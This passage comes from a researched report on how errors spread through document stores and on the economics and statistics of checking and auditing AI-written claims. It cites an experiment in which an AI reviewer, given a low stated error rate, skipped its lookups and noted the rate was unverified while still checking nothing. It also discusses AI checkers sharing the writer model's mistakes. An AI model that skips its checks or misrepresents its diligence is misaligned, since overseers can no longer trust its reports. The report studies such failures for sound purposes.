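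Agents became more likely to repeat an error as more of the records they saw contained it, which made runs less likely to end with an intermediate level of contamination. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agent with a program that ignored the records and gave false answers at a fixed rate, far more runs ended at intermediate levels.

A simple rule shows how repetition can produce such a split. Suppose a system reads three randomly chosen passages about a fact and repeats whatever at least two of them say. If a share x of the passages is wrong, its answer is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. This is 2.8% when x is 10%, so the store gets cleaner, and 97.2% when x is 90%, so the store gets worse. The share equation doesn't show this because it averages over subjects. In a store with 2% contamination, the rule would tend to remove the errors if there were a few on every subject, but would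 make them permanent if they made up nearly everything on one subject in fifty.

The experiment exaggerates the risk in one respect, because the agents could not have learned the invented facts in training. When the facts were capitals of real places, an agent shown only false records repeated the error 71% of the time for the third of facts that models recalled least reliably, and 41% of the time for the third they recalled most reliably. These rates measure h under heavy exposure, and they suggest that 0.8 is too high for familiar facts but less so for an institution's private figures.

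The outcome also depends on how records are selected. When Chen and colleagues used a search system that ranked records by similarity to the question, stores that began 10% false ended mostly false in 3% of runs, compared with 53% under random selection. Stores that began 90% false ended mostly false every time. Ordinary search may therefore make the outcome depend more on the share of records that are false at the start.

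One attempt to fix the stores was a rule that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority. In stores that were already mostly false, the rule rejected corrections, and every model's store ended about 99% false. A second attempt added 15 true records during the 150 steps. When they were added early, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 40% when they were added late and 47% when none were added. An early correction goes into a smaller store, so it makes up a larger share of what the agent reads next.

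### What checks miss and what they damage

The formula for R also assumes that every error faces the same chance of detection at every step. But an error that one check misses may be the kind that the next check will miss too. Suppose a check catches half of all errors because it finds every wrong date and no wrong interpretation. With k = 2 and h = 0.8, R is zero for wrong dates and 1.6 for wrong interpretations, so the wrong interpretations keep spreading even though the average R of 0.8 suggests that errors die out.

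This is a particular danger when one AI system checks another. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save their past answers with a grade and consult them later. They argue that adding a second grader helps only if its grades track correctness and its mistakes are unrelated to the first grader's. In their tests, stronger models, models from other developers and panels of graders were not independent enough. They suggest other kinds of checks, such as running a program or looking up evidence.

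Checks can also turn right claims into wrong ones. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) includes this effect in its formula for the error rate after correction, but the share equation leaves it out. If 3% of claims are wrong and a check repairs 30% of those, the error rate falls by 0.9 percentage points. Right claims far outnumber wrong ones, so the check would cancel that gain if it made just 0.93% of the right claims wrong.

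Corrections may also fail to reach the copies. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that at least 124 of 1,764 errors (7.0%) that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws still appeared on web pages, 113 of them outside EU websites. The researchers read no more than five pages for each correction, so the true share may be higher. Estimating c from corrections to original documents will overstate it, because each uncorrected copy can still pass on the error.

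### Errors that do no harm

R counts affected documents, regardless of how much harm the error does. A wrong page number can spread to dozens of papers and waste only a minute of each reader's time. Its harmlessness may even help it spread, because nobody acts on it and discovers the problem. Measurements of R based on misprints may therefore be too high for errors that cause visible failures. They could be too low for false claims that suit the people citing them, like the belief about muscle disease that Greenberg traced.

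There is a little evidence on whether trivial errors last longer. The study of corrected errors also searched for 2,321 known mistakes in the documents that define Internet standards and found 60 still in circulation. These included 38 of the 1,247 mistakes classed as technical (3.0%) and 22 of the other 1,074 (2.0%), so trivial mistakes did not last longer in this sample. The result is fragile, because only two of the 60 cases remained under a stricter rule for dating the corrections.

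Expected harm depends on the number of affected documents, the chance that somebody relies on the error in each, and how much harm results when they do. An error with R = 0.8 reaches five documents on average. If each has a 1% chance of changing a decision, the error changes 0.05 decisions. An error with R = 0.32 reaches about 1.5 documents, but with a 50% chance for each, it changes about 0.74 decisions. If each changed decision does the same harm, the error that spreads less does about 15 times as much expected harm.

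## What checking costs and which claims are worth it

An AI system can write a report with 300 claims in minutes. If a person needs eight minutes to check each claim against its source, checking them all takes 40 hours. At $60 an hour, checking costs $8 per claim and $2,400 for the report.

AI drafts of real work also take much longer to review than to produce. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) analyses results from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. GPT-5 drafted a piece of work in about 4.5 minutes, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review it. The expert would have taken 404 minutes to do the task alone, so a good draft still saved time. But if an expert reviews every draft, even a flawless AI that wrote instantly would make the work only 3.7 times as fast.

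### How long a check takes

The time it takes to check a claim depends largely on how much of the searching somebody has already done. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, timed people comparing AI answers with a short article they could open beside them. Participants averaged 46 seconds on the answers they judged correctly.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid three annotators to each check the same 1,952 claims from AI answers to questions about misinformation in Japan. Each judgement took about three minutes and cost $2.50, but software had already collected up to ten web pages per claim. The three judgements together cost $7.50 per claim, close to the assumed $8.

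Research reports take much longer to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) needed more than 400 hours of expert work to settle 944 claims from AI-written reports, or over 25 minutes per claim. That time includes three later rounds in which experts reconsidered disputed verdicts.

| Task | Minutes per claim | Hours for 300 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an answer with a short article (Irons and colleagues) | 0.8 | 4 |
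| Judge a claim from pages already collected (Niwa and colleagues) | 3 | 15 |
| Assumption in the example | 8 | 40 |
| Settle a specialist research claim (Huang and colleagues) | over 25 | over 127 |

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × q × L × M > C

The inputs are:

- p, the chance that the claim is wrong
- q, the chance that the check finds the error
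- L, the expected loss in each affected document
- M, the number of documents the error would affect, which is 1/(1 − R) on average when its reproduction number R is below 1
- C, the cost of the check

Suppose p is 1%, q is 0.9, L is $400 and C is $8. If the error would stay in one document, the check prevents an expected loss of $3.60, so it isn't worth making. If the error would reach five documents, the check prevents an expected loss of $18 and is worthwhile. The break-even point is about 2.2 documents.

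L already allows for the chance that nobody acts on the error. An L of $400 per document could mean a 1% chance of a $40,000 mistake. M should include only the documents that the check can still protect, so a check does the most good before anyone files the report.

Applying one average to every claim wastes money. Suppose an error would cost $4,000 in each of 30 claims and nothing in the other 270. The average over all 300 is still $400, and under the rule with M = 1, no claim would be checked. But checking only the 30 important claims would cost $240 and prevent an expected loss of $1,080.

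Some automated systems already choose claims this way. The software in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) checks up to ten of a paper's most important cited statements, then up to three more that look suspicious. In the rule, important statements have a high L and suspicious ones have a high p. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) recommends prioritizing citations that support central conclusions, numbers or choices of method.

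Lijo models how long to spend looking for an error in a draft. Each extra minute of searching yields less than the one before. In this model, checking saves time only if the share of drafts with an error exceeds f/(c − r), where f is the average time needed to find an error, c the time lost if it is missed and r the time needed to repair it. With f = 5 minutes, c = 600 and r = 10, the threshold is 0.85%.

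While the model's error rate is above that threshold, someone who checks for the ideal length of time lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts. A better model lets that person check faster, but just as many errors get through until the model's error rate falls below the threshold. This result assumes a particular relationship between checking time and the chance of finding an error, and it does not hold exactly under other assumptions.

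In the same model, underestimating the error rate can lose more time than overestimating it. If more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error and a worker believes the rate is a tenth of what it is, the worker saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but causes about 46 minutes of extra losses later. Believing the rate is ten times too high wastes only about seven minutes. An institution that doesn't know its error rate should therefore guess high until it has done a sampling audit.

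### Who pays for the check

A check by the writer can protect every later reader, but the writer gets little of the benefit. In the five-document example, the check costs $8 and prevents $18 of expected losses, but only $3.60 of those losses comes from the writer's own document. A writer who considers only that document won't check. Each later reader faces much the same calculation, so perhaps nobody checks, although the institution would gain $10 per claim if somebody did. If all five people checked, they would spend $40 on work that the first could have done for $8.

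Fahn and Li suggest that firms treat catching a subtle error as a reason to promote someone. The person best placed to check would then share in what the check saves other people.

Readers can also save time by relying on an author's reputation. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. They verify papers only by authors with middling reputations, because papers by lesser-known authors aren't worth the effort and those by well-regarded authors seem safe. As writing takes less effort, papers multiply while readers' time stays fixed, so the range of reputations they check narrows from both ends. It widens again only if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Kuhle offers no data, but the model suggests that users of any document store may do the least checking on the reports they trust most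 and therefore copy most.

The best-known attempt to measure how much time readers lose is a September 2025 survey of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. BetterUp, an online coaching company, ran it with the Stanford Social Media Lab. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received workslop in the previous month. Those who had received it reported spending an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each incident, about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender had done the work properly.

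Fortune (2025) reported that just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level and 16% came from managers. *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck* (MacLellan, 2025) quotes a project manager who redid a supervisor's work because she felt uncomfortable asking for a better version. The supervisor saved time and may never have learned how much extra work the document caused.

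These figures are rough because respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop and estimated the time from memory. The survey also did not measure how many factual errors the documents contained. BetterUp converts the time into $186 a month per employee and more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would be about $22 million a year. The smaller total makes sense only if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop.

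BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its chief executive and chief scientist co-wrote a follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), which recommends training and a more trusting workplace culture. In the same survey, 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues at least some unhelpful or low-quality AI work. Most blamed having too much to do. This result is more persuasive because people have little reason to exaggerate their own poor work.

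### How well people catch errors

The example's q of 0.9 is optimistic for a person reading fluent text. Irons and colleagues recruited 162 people online to judge AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, after making about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the whole article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

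| Help provided | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from each group's acceptance rate and overall accuracy. Overall accuracy hardly differed between groups, because people who accept almost everything also accept nearly all the right answers. With the values from the five-document example, replacing the article with the AI explanation would save about 34 cents of working time per claim but add more than $6 in expected losses.

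However, the explanations were unusually misleading, because the researchers had instructed the AI to justify each answer, whether right or wrong, but told participants that it would check the answer. For answers that summarised several points, people with the whole article seemed to do better than those with the paragraphs, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Experts also miss errors. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI reports in their own fields and hid 143 test claims among them, most of them altered to be wrong. The specialists knew there would be hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by calling every test claim unsupported.

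The specialists did much better after reading an AI checker's verdict and reasons. Their score rose to about 80% after one round and 90.9% after three, with a stronger checker each time. In the first round, the AI wrongly contradicted a correct specialist on about 16% of all the test claims, and the specialists gave way on about one in six of those. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims repeatedly. Still, people who make their own judgement and then see evidence seem less likely to defer to a wrong AI than people who see its explanation first.

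Other AI tools have also helped people check documents faster and better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who checked court filings with an assistant that cited its sources were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked 24% to 34% faster. Student reviewers who used *FactReview* (2026), an AI tool that checks a paper's claims, found 9.4 known problems per paper in 24.8 minutes, while those in a comparison condition found 5.6 in 95.6 minutes.

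### When review becomes a formality

A reviewer who finds almost nothing wrong has less reason to keep looking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI gets more accurate. Greater volume can also outweigh better accuracy. If applications to an agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

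By contrast, review can work very well when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools in health care, reports that human reviewers reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It warns that omissions may still be especially hard to spot.

Lijo tested how a stated error rate affects reviewing, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model received briefs with nine financial figures and could look up each figure in company filings. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the model the true rate, none of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. A warning to treat the rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the model wrote that the rate was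 unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment shows how an outdated or vendor-supplied accuracy figure could stop a review process that otherwise works. It isn't direct evidence about people, though, and the model's choice was reasonable given the costs in its instructions.

Surveys suggest that many people already skip checks. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one in which fewer than a third of users verified AI content, and another in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. In a survey of 94 researchers reported in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. Adding an automated first check could make this worse, since Fahn and Li cite evidence that people check less carefully after an algorithm has been used.

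### What AI checkers can do

Checking whether a cited work exists is the easiest job to automate. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from computer science papers through software that searched bibliographic databases and the web. It flagged 2,530, which 16 people checked by hand over about a month. They found that 739 of these, or 29%, were invalid. Most of the others were real papers that the software had failed to match, so a flagged reference needs a manual check before anyone can call it fabricated.

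The researchers also checked 400 references that the software had passed and found no invalid ones. Any single passed reference is therefore likely to be valid, but the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 0.75%, which would mean more than 16,000 missed references in the whole collection.

Asking language models whether references were valid worked far worse than searching databases. Thirteen models, most released in 2025, averaged 38% accuracy on 100 references, although all had online search enabled. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to replace a database search with a model's judgement.

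Tools that compare references with databases cannot detect quotation errors, as *SemanticCite* (2025) points out. A checker has to read the source to find them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested language models on this task between November 2024 and January 2025. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 69% accuracy with either of two methods. It found only 25% of the wrong citations when given the whole cited article, and 51% when given the five most relevant sentences, which software had picked out first.

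The checkers had the same accuracy score, but one found twice as many errors as another. Accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare, because if 1% of claims were wrong, a checker that approved everything would be 99% accurate. Buyers should ask what share of errors a checker finds and how often it flags correct claims. The test labels are also uncertain, because the people who labelled the citations agreed only modestly about which were accurate.

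Results from 2026 are better, though they come from different tests. Niwa and colleagues gave models the relevant web page and asked whether it supported, contradicted or failed to settle a claim. GPT-5.1 was right 74.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.6%. Both did worse on claims that directly answered the user's question, scoring 70.7% and 67.0%. This is a reason for people to check the main claims themselves, even if they leave the supporting details to software.

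On specialist research claims, the checker built by Huang and colleagues was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1, at a cost of $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% accurate with GPT-5. Checking claims in groups of ten with GPT-4.1 lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. Simpler tools cost less. *Understanding before verifying* reports a cost of about $0.011 per citation, and *RefVerifier* (2026) took a median of 11 minutes to process a whole manuscript.

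Such checkers are most useful for deciding what a person should check. The GPT-5 scores imply that the *DeepFact* checker caught about 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 8% of supported ones. In a 300-claim report with three errors, it would flag about 26 claims. At $1.16 per claim for the AI and $8 for each flagged claim that a person then checks, the total is about $560, compared with $2,400 for a person to check every claim. If the person confirms 90% of the flagged errors, the two steps together find 72% of all errors. Checking would then be worth the cost even with M = 1, because it would prevent $864 of expected losses.

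### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

That calculation assumes the checker finds the writer's errors as readily as those in the test. Researchers planted nearly half of the unsupported claims in the *DeepFact* test, and a checker may do worse on mistakes that a similar model makes naturally. Kuhle cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

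In Kuhle's model, an AI reviewer that favours work agreeing with it can make it easier for the AI's errors to become the majority view. Suppose independent papers are right 80% of the time, but an AI system is wrong on some question. A summary of the majority view stays correct as long as fewer than 37.5% of the papers copy the AI's answer. If an AI reviewer also rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, that limit falls to about 17%, because the rejected papers include the ones that could correct the mistake.

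Requiring the checker to open the source should reduce this danger. Whenever Lijo's AI reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief. All the errors it missed were in figures it had not looked up. Reading the source protects less against misinterpretation, since both models may misread the same passage in the same way.

The report around a claim can also mislead a checker. When Niwa and colleagues showed a small open model the full AI answer along with the claim and its evidence, the share of claims it marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%. The two commercial models were much less affected. Giving the checker only the source, the claim, and enough context to make the claim clear would avoid the problem.

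### Alternatives to checking everything

An institution can also reduce how much checking it needs. The table below compares several ways of handling the 300-claim report, with p = 1%, q = 0.9 for a person and L = $400. An error reaches five documents if the institution files the report and one if it doesn't.

| Option | Cost of checking | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
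| File it unchecked | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| A person checks every claim | $2,400 | $600 | $3,000 |
| AI checks first, a person checks flagged claims | $560 | $1,680 | $2,240 |
| Link claims to passages, a person checks all | $1,200 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Use it once and don't file it | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Cut it to 75 claims, a person checks all | $600 | $150 | $750 |

The shorter report has the lowest total if the claims it leaves out are worth little, and many of them may be. Niwa and colleagues studied answers from older models and found that only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, while 9% were irrelevant. A writer who cuts such claims avoids checking them and removes any errors they contain. However, the remaining claims may matter more than average, so the true saving is probably smaller than the table shows.

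Linking each claim to a passage makes the check itself faster. The table assumes that it halves the time, as *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) found when comparing short highlighted passages with citations of whole documents. But according to *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), forcing models to cite individual sentences can make their citations less accurate, and a reader may have to piece together nine scattered fragments to check one statement. Whole paragraphs, which worked well for Irons and colleagues, may be a better compromise.

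Not filing the report prevents later documents and search systems from copying its errors. Somebody who needs the same information later can ask a newer model, although it may make the same mistake. But the institution loses a record of what it based its decision on, and later readers lose whatever was useful in the report. In this example, filing it unchecked makes sense only if those readers would gain more than $4,800. If AI and a person check it first, the threshold falls to about $1,040.

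## Designing a sampling audit of a document store

A *sampling audit* checks a random sample of claims against their sources to estimate the error rate of the whole store. Few institutions know this rate, but the rule for when a check is worthwhile and the model of contamination both depend on it. At the eight minutes per claim assumed earlier, checking a sample of 300 takes 40 hours, whether the store holds ten thousand claims or ten million.

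### The procedure

1. Choose the claim as the unit to count, and write down how to split a sentence into claims.
2. List the documents in the store, with the number of claims in each.
3. Draw claims at random from that list.
4. Compare each claim with its original source.
5. Record how serious each error is, and which claims nobody could check.
6. Estimate the error rate and its margin of uncertainty.
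7. Take the action that the institution chose in advance for that error rate.

The claim is a better unit than the document because the share of documents with an error depends on their length. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, 26% of 30-claim memos contain an error, compared with 95% of 300-claim reports. If the audit counted documents, a department could improve its record just by splitting long reports into short ones.

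An audit can miss the worst material if the list it samples from is incomplete. The *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, for example, left out references without standard identifiers, and invented works often lack them. The auditor must also decide whether five copies of a claim count once or five times. Counting every copy measures how often readers meet an error, while counting distinct claims measures how many mistakes need fixing.

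To give every claim an equal chance of being checked, an auditor can pick a document with probability proportional to its number of claims, pick one claim from it at random, and repeat. If every document were equally likely to be picked, claims in short memos would be overrepresented.

The institution should fix the sample size and the pass threshold before anyone sees a result. Suppose a store passes if auditors find no errors in 60 sampled claims. A store with 5% of its claims wrong will pass 4.6% of the time. If managers can order a fresh sample after each failure, up to five samples in all, the same store will pass 21% of the time.

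### Checking and grading the claims

Auditors need the original source because summaries can introduce errors. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a news article about the *Lancet* audit, states that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two fabricated references and 246 had at least three. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives the number of affected papers as 2,810, which is the sum of 2,564 and 246. So 2,564 is probably the number of papers with one or two fabricated references, and an auditor who relied on the news article would approve a wrong total.

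Official records can also be wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references from computing education papers where the reference's author list did not seem to match the publisher's records. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the published PDF but garbled in the publisher's data.

Another 225 of the 828 references had errors in the author list. These would count as hallucinations under a classification by other researchers, but most just left out one or more authors. Denny and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained verifiably fabricated details. They searched by hand for these 225 works and for 239 others whose titles had no match in a database, and confirmed 30 hallucinated references among the 464. Thirteen cited works that did not exist, and 17 combined a real title with invented details.

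A manager would learn very little from a count that treats all these errors alike, so an institution could use four grades: slips that still let a reader find the source, claims with only partial support, claims with no support, and unsupported claims that could change a decision. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit should have separated references critical to a paper's science from less important ones. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) singles out papers in which citations serve as data.

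Auditors also need a rule for claims they cannot check. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* reports an audit of 500 answers about orthodontics from five language models. The researchers found hallucinations in 89.8% of answers when they counted uncheckable citations as errors, and in 74.2% when they did not.

The author can sometimes explain an odd reference. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes references with the right authors, journal and page numbers but a very different title. The investigators contacted several of the researchers involved and learned that the cause was often a technical problem, such as faulty bibliography software, so they left these references out of their count.

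A sensible test for the claims that remain unresolved comes from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies. Auditors ask whether their conclusion would change if every item they could not examine were wrong. If so, they look for other evidence. With three errors and six unresolved claims in a sample of 300, the estimated error rate is between 1% and 3%, so an institution with a threshold of 2% would need more evidence.

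### How much a sample can show

If a share p of claims is wrong, a random sample of n claims contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true error rate were above this bound, a sample with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound is higher when the sample does contain errors:

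| Errors found | Upper bound from 60 claims | Upper bound from 300 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

The PCAOB standard uses the same arithmetic. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% error rate may accept the result if a sample of 60 items contains no errors, but two or more errors make the risk of exceeding that rate too high. Although two errors in 60 is only 3.3%, the upper bound on the true rate is above 5%.

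An institution that expects some errors and wants to estimate the rate within a margin e can use

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

where p is a guess at the error rate. If p is about 3%, a margin of two percentage points either way requires 280 claims, or 37 hours of checking. A margin of one point requires about 1,120 claims and 149 hours, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. A first sample of 60 can supply the guess. The formula becomes unreliable when the sample is likely to contain only a few errors, and the upper bounds are then a better guide.

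The one-point margin requires close to 1,120 checks for any store much larger than the sample. A smaller store needs fewer, about 530 if it holds only 1,000 claims.

### Errors that come in clusters

These formulas assume that errors are independent, but errors often cluster in a few documents. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports 38 untraceable citations in a set of 353 conference papers, all in 13 of the papers. An auditor who picked 20 of the 353 at random and checked every reference would find none of the 38 nearly half the time.

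Statisticians measure this loss of information with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of claims drawn from each document, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 if errors are unrelated to 1 if a document's claims are all right or all wrong together. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. With ρ at 0.1, these are the results for 300 claims:

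| Documents sampled | Claims from each | Equivalent independent claims | Approximate upper bound if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 3.8% |

Since finding and opening each document takes time, checking three claims from each of 100 documents may be the best compromise. How much errors cluster varies between collections. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated references spread thinly over many papers, while seven of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed were in a single paper. An auditor can't know in advance which pattern a store has, so it helps that spreading the sample protects against both.

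### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes an institution needs a decision more than an estimate, such as whether to file a consultant's 10,000 AI-written claims. Manufacturers face the same choice with batches of parts. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks n items from a batch and rejects the whole batch if more than c are defective. NIST, the US standards agency, explains the method in *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, part of one of its handbooks.

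A plan's *operating curve* shows how the chance of acceptance falls as batches get worse. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3. The chance of acceptance is the probability of finding at most three errors:

P(accept) = Σ [n!/(d!(n − d)!)] p^d (1 − p)^(n − d), summed over d = 0 to c

The curve starts almost flat. Inspectors accept 99.8% of batches in which 1% of claims are wrong and 93% of those in which 3% are wrong. The acceptance rate then drops steeply, to 74% at an error rate of 5% and 50% at 7%, before levelling off towards zero, with 22% at 10% and about 12% at 12%. This plan would be too lenient for most document stores, since it accepts about three out of four batches in which 5% of claims are wrong.

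An institution can instead choose two points on the curve and solve for n and c. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, inspectors usually allow a 5% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. If a good batch has 1% of its claims wrong and a bad one has 3%, the smallest plan that meets both limits is to check 390 claims and accept the batch if no more than seven are wrong. The chance of acceptance is then about 96% at an error rate of 1%, 48% at 2%, 10% at 3% and 1% at 4%. The checks would take 52 hours.

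Suppose staff check every claim in a rejected batch and correct all the errors. With NIST's plan and batches of 10,000 claims, the average share of wrong claims left after inspection peaks at 3.7%, when 6% of incoming claims are wrong. At higher incoming error rates, this share falls because inspectors reject most batches. But the average number of checks per batch rises from 70 at an error rate of 1% to 753 at 3% and 3,836 at 6%. Real reviewers also miss errors, so the store would contain somewhat more errors than this calculation suggests.

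The handbook page's worked example mistakenly gives 0.00278 as the average contamination for batches with 3% of items wrong. The page's formula and table both give 0.0278, so anyone who copied the number from the example would understate contamination tenfold.

### Weighting claims by what depends on them

Financial auditors care more about a wrong million-dollar invoice than a wrong ten-dollar one. *Audit sampling*, from the accountancy body ACCA, describes a value-weighted method called monetary unit sampling. The auditor picks dollars at random from the accounts and checks the invoice each one belongs to, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be picked as a $100 invoice. Auditors check all of the very largest items and, under the PCAOB standard, leave them out of the sample.

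An institution can weight each claim by the loss an error would cause and the number of later documents that use the claim. Suppose 1,000 of a store's 10,000 claims support decisions and get a weight of 10, while the others get a weight of 1. The claims that support decisions then have 10,000 of the total weight of 19,000. A sample of 300 claims drawn in proportion to weight would include about 158 of them, compared with about 30 in an ordinary random sample.

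Auditors must undo the weighting if they want the plain error rate. Suppose they find three errors among the 158 important claims (1.9%) and seven among the other 142 (4.9%). Since important claims make up a tenth of the store, the overall error rate is 0.1 × 1.9% + 0.9 × 4.9%, or about 4.6%. Dividing the ten errors by all 300 claims gives 3.3%, which is also useful but estimates the share of the total weight that belongs to wrong claims.

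Review articles deserve extra weight in the sample because later authors copy from them heavily. CIDRAP also reports that the *Lancet* audit found fabricated references in 16.7 of every 10,000 reviews, compared with 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers.

The accounting method can fail when the recorded value is a poor guide to the possible loss. The National Academies note that it assumes errors are overstatements no larger than the recorded amount. An invoice recorded at $100 that should be $100,000 will probably be missed. Similarly, a wrong drug dose in an obscure note might get a low weight because nobody has used the note yet. Every claim therefore needs a minimum chance of selection.

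*Monetary Unit Acceptance Sampling*, a thesis on auditing, develops sampling plans that combine weighting with a decision to accept or reject. Some of the plans are sequential, so the auditor can stop early if the evidence is clear.

### The audit that found 17%

The decay model in *The 17% Gap* rests on a seriously flawed audit. In January 2026, İlter reported on 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI. Software extracted each reference from the PDF, checked any arXiv number or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), and otherwise searched two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, for a similar title. If the best match was less than 50% similar, the software labeled the reference a "phantom". It labeled 939 references (17.0%) phantoms and could not classify another 32.3%.

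İlter later audited the references again. The paper's revised abstract reports that none of the 939 references the first audit flagged was fabricated, and puts the true fabrication rate at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The first audit missed all 13, 11 of which were in two papers.

The first version's own account of its method reveals four mistakes that help explain this:

1. *Damaged text counted as missing works.* The paper described 737 of the 939 phantoms as real papers whose references the software had garbled while reading the PDF. Leaving these out would have cut the rate to 3.7%.
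2. *Broken identifiers counted against the reference.* Another 154 phantoms had DOIs that led nowhere, but the software had cut at least 33 of these short. If an arXiv number failed, the software declared a phantom without even searching for the title.
3. *Absence from a database counted as non-existence.* İlter called the last 48 phantoms pure hallucinations because the databases returned nothing similar. Surveys of AI often cite software, technical reports and blog posts that such databases leave out. İlter acknowledged this gap for the unclassified references, but then assumed that 30% of them were phantoms too and suggested a true rate of 26.7%.
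4. *No reported hand check of the flags.* İlter used 100 hand-checked citations to set the similarity thresholds, but the paper describes no manual check of the 939 results. Other reasonable thresholds gave rates from 14.2% to 21.3%, a warning that the result depended on the software's settings.

The fourth mistake would have taken the least work to avoid, since checking 30 randomly chosen flags would take about four hours. If that check had found no fabrications, the upper bound on the fabricated share would have been about 10% of all flags, or less than 2% of the references.

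İlter gave a 95% confidence interval of 16.0% to 18.0%, but the corrected rate is far outside it. Such an interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which items are drawn. Auditors call the risk of error from other causes, such as using the wrong test or misreading the evidence, *nonsampling risk*, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The interval was too narrow even for sampling error. Flag rates varied so much between papers, from 0% to 58.8%, that the 5,514 references provided only as much information as about 350 independent ones.

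The corrected rate is also uncertain. If the 13 fabrications were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.08% to 0.25%. But two papers contain 11 of the 13, so another set of surveys could easily have a very different rate. At 0.14%, the half-life in İlter's decay model would be about 480 generations of papers instead of 3.7.

No later paper seems to have repeated the 17% figure. Reviews of research on fabricated references by Badalova and Mayr and by Denny and colleagues don't cite İlter. However, the original claim survives in at least one automated copy, a web page that still shows the first abstract of İlter's paper with an AI-generated summary that mentions "systemic issues in digital reference integrity". An AI system that retrieved this page would find no sign of the correction.

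### Why most flags are wrong when errors are rare

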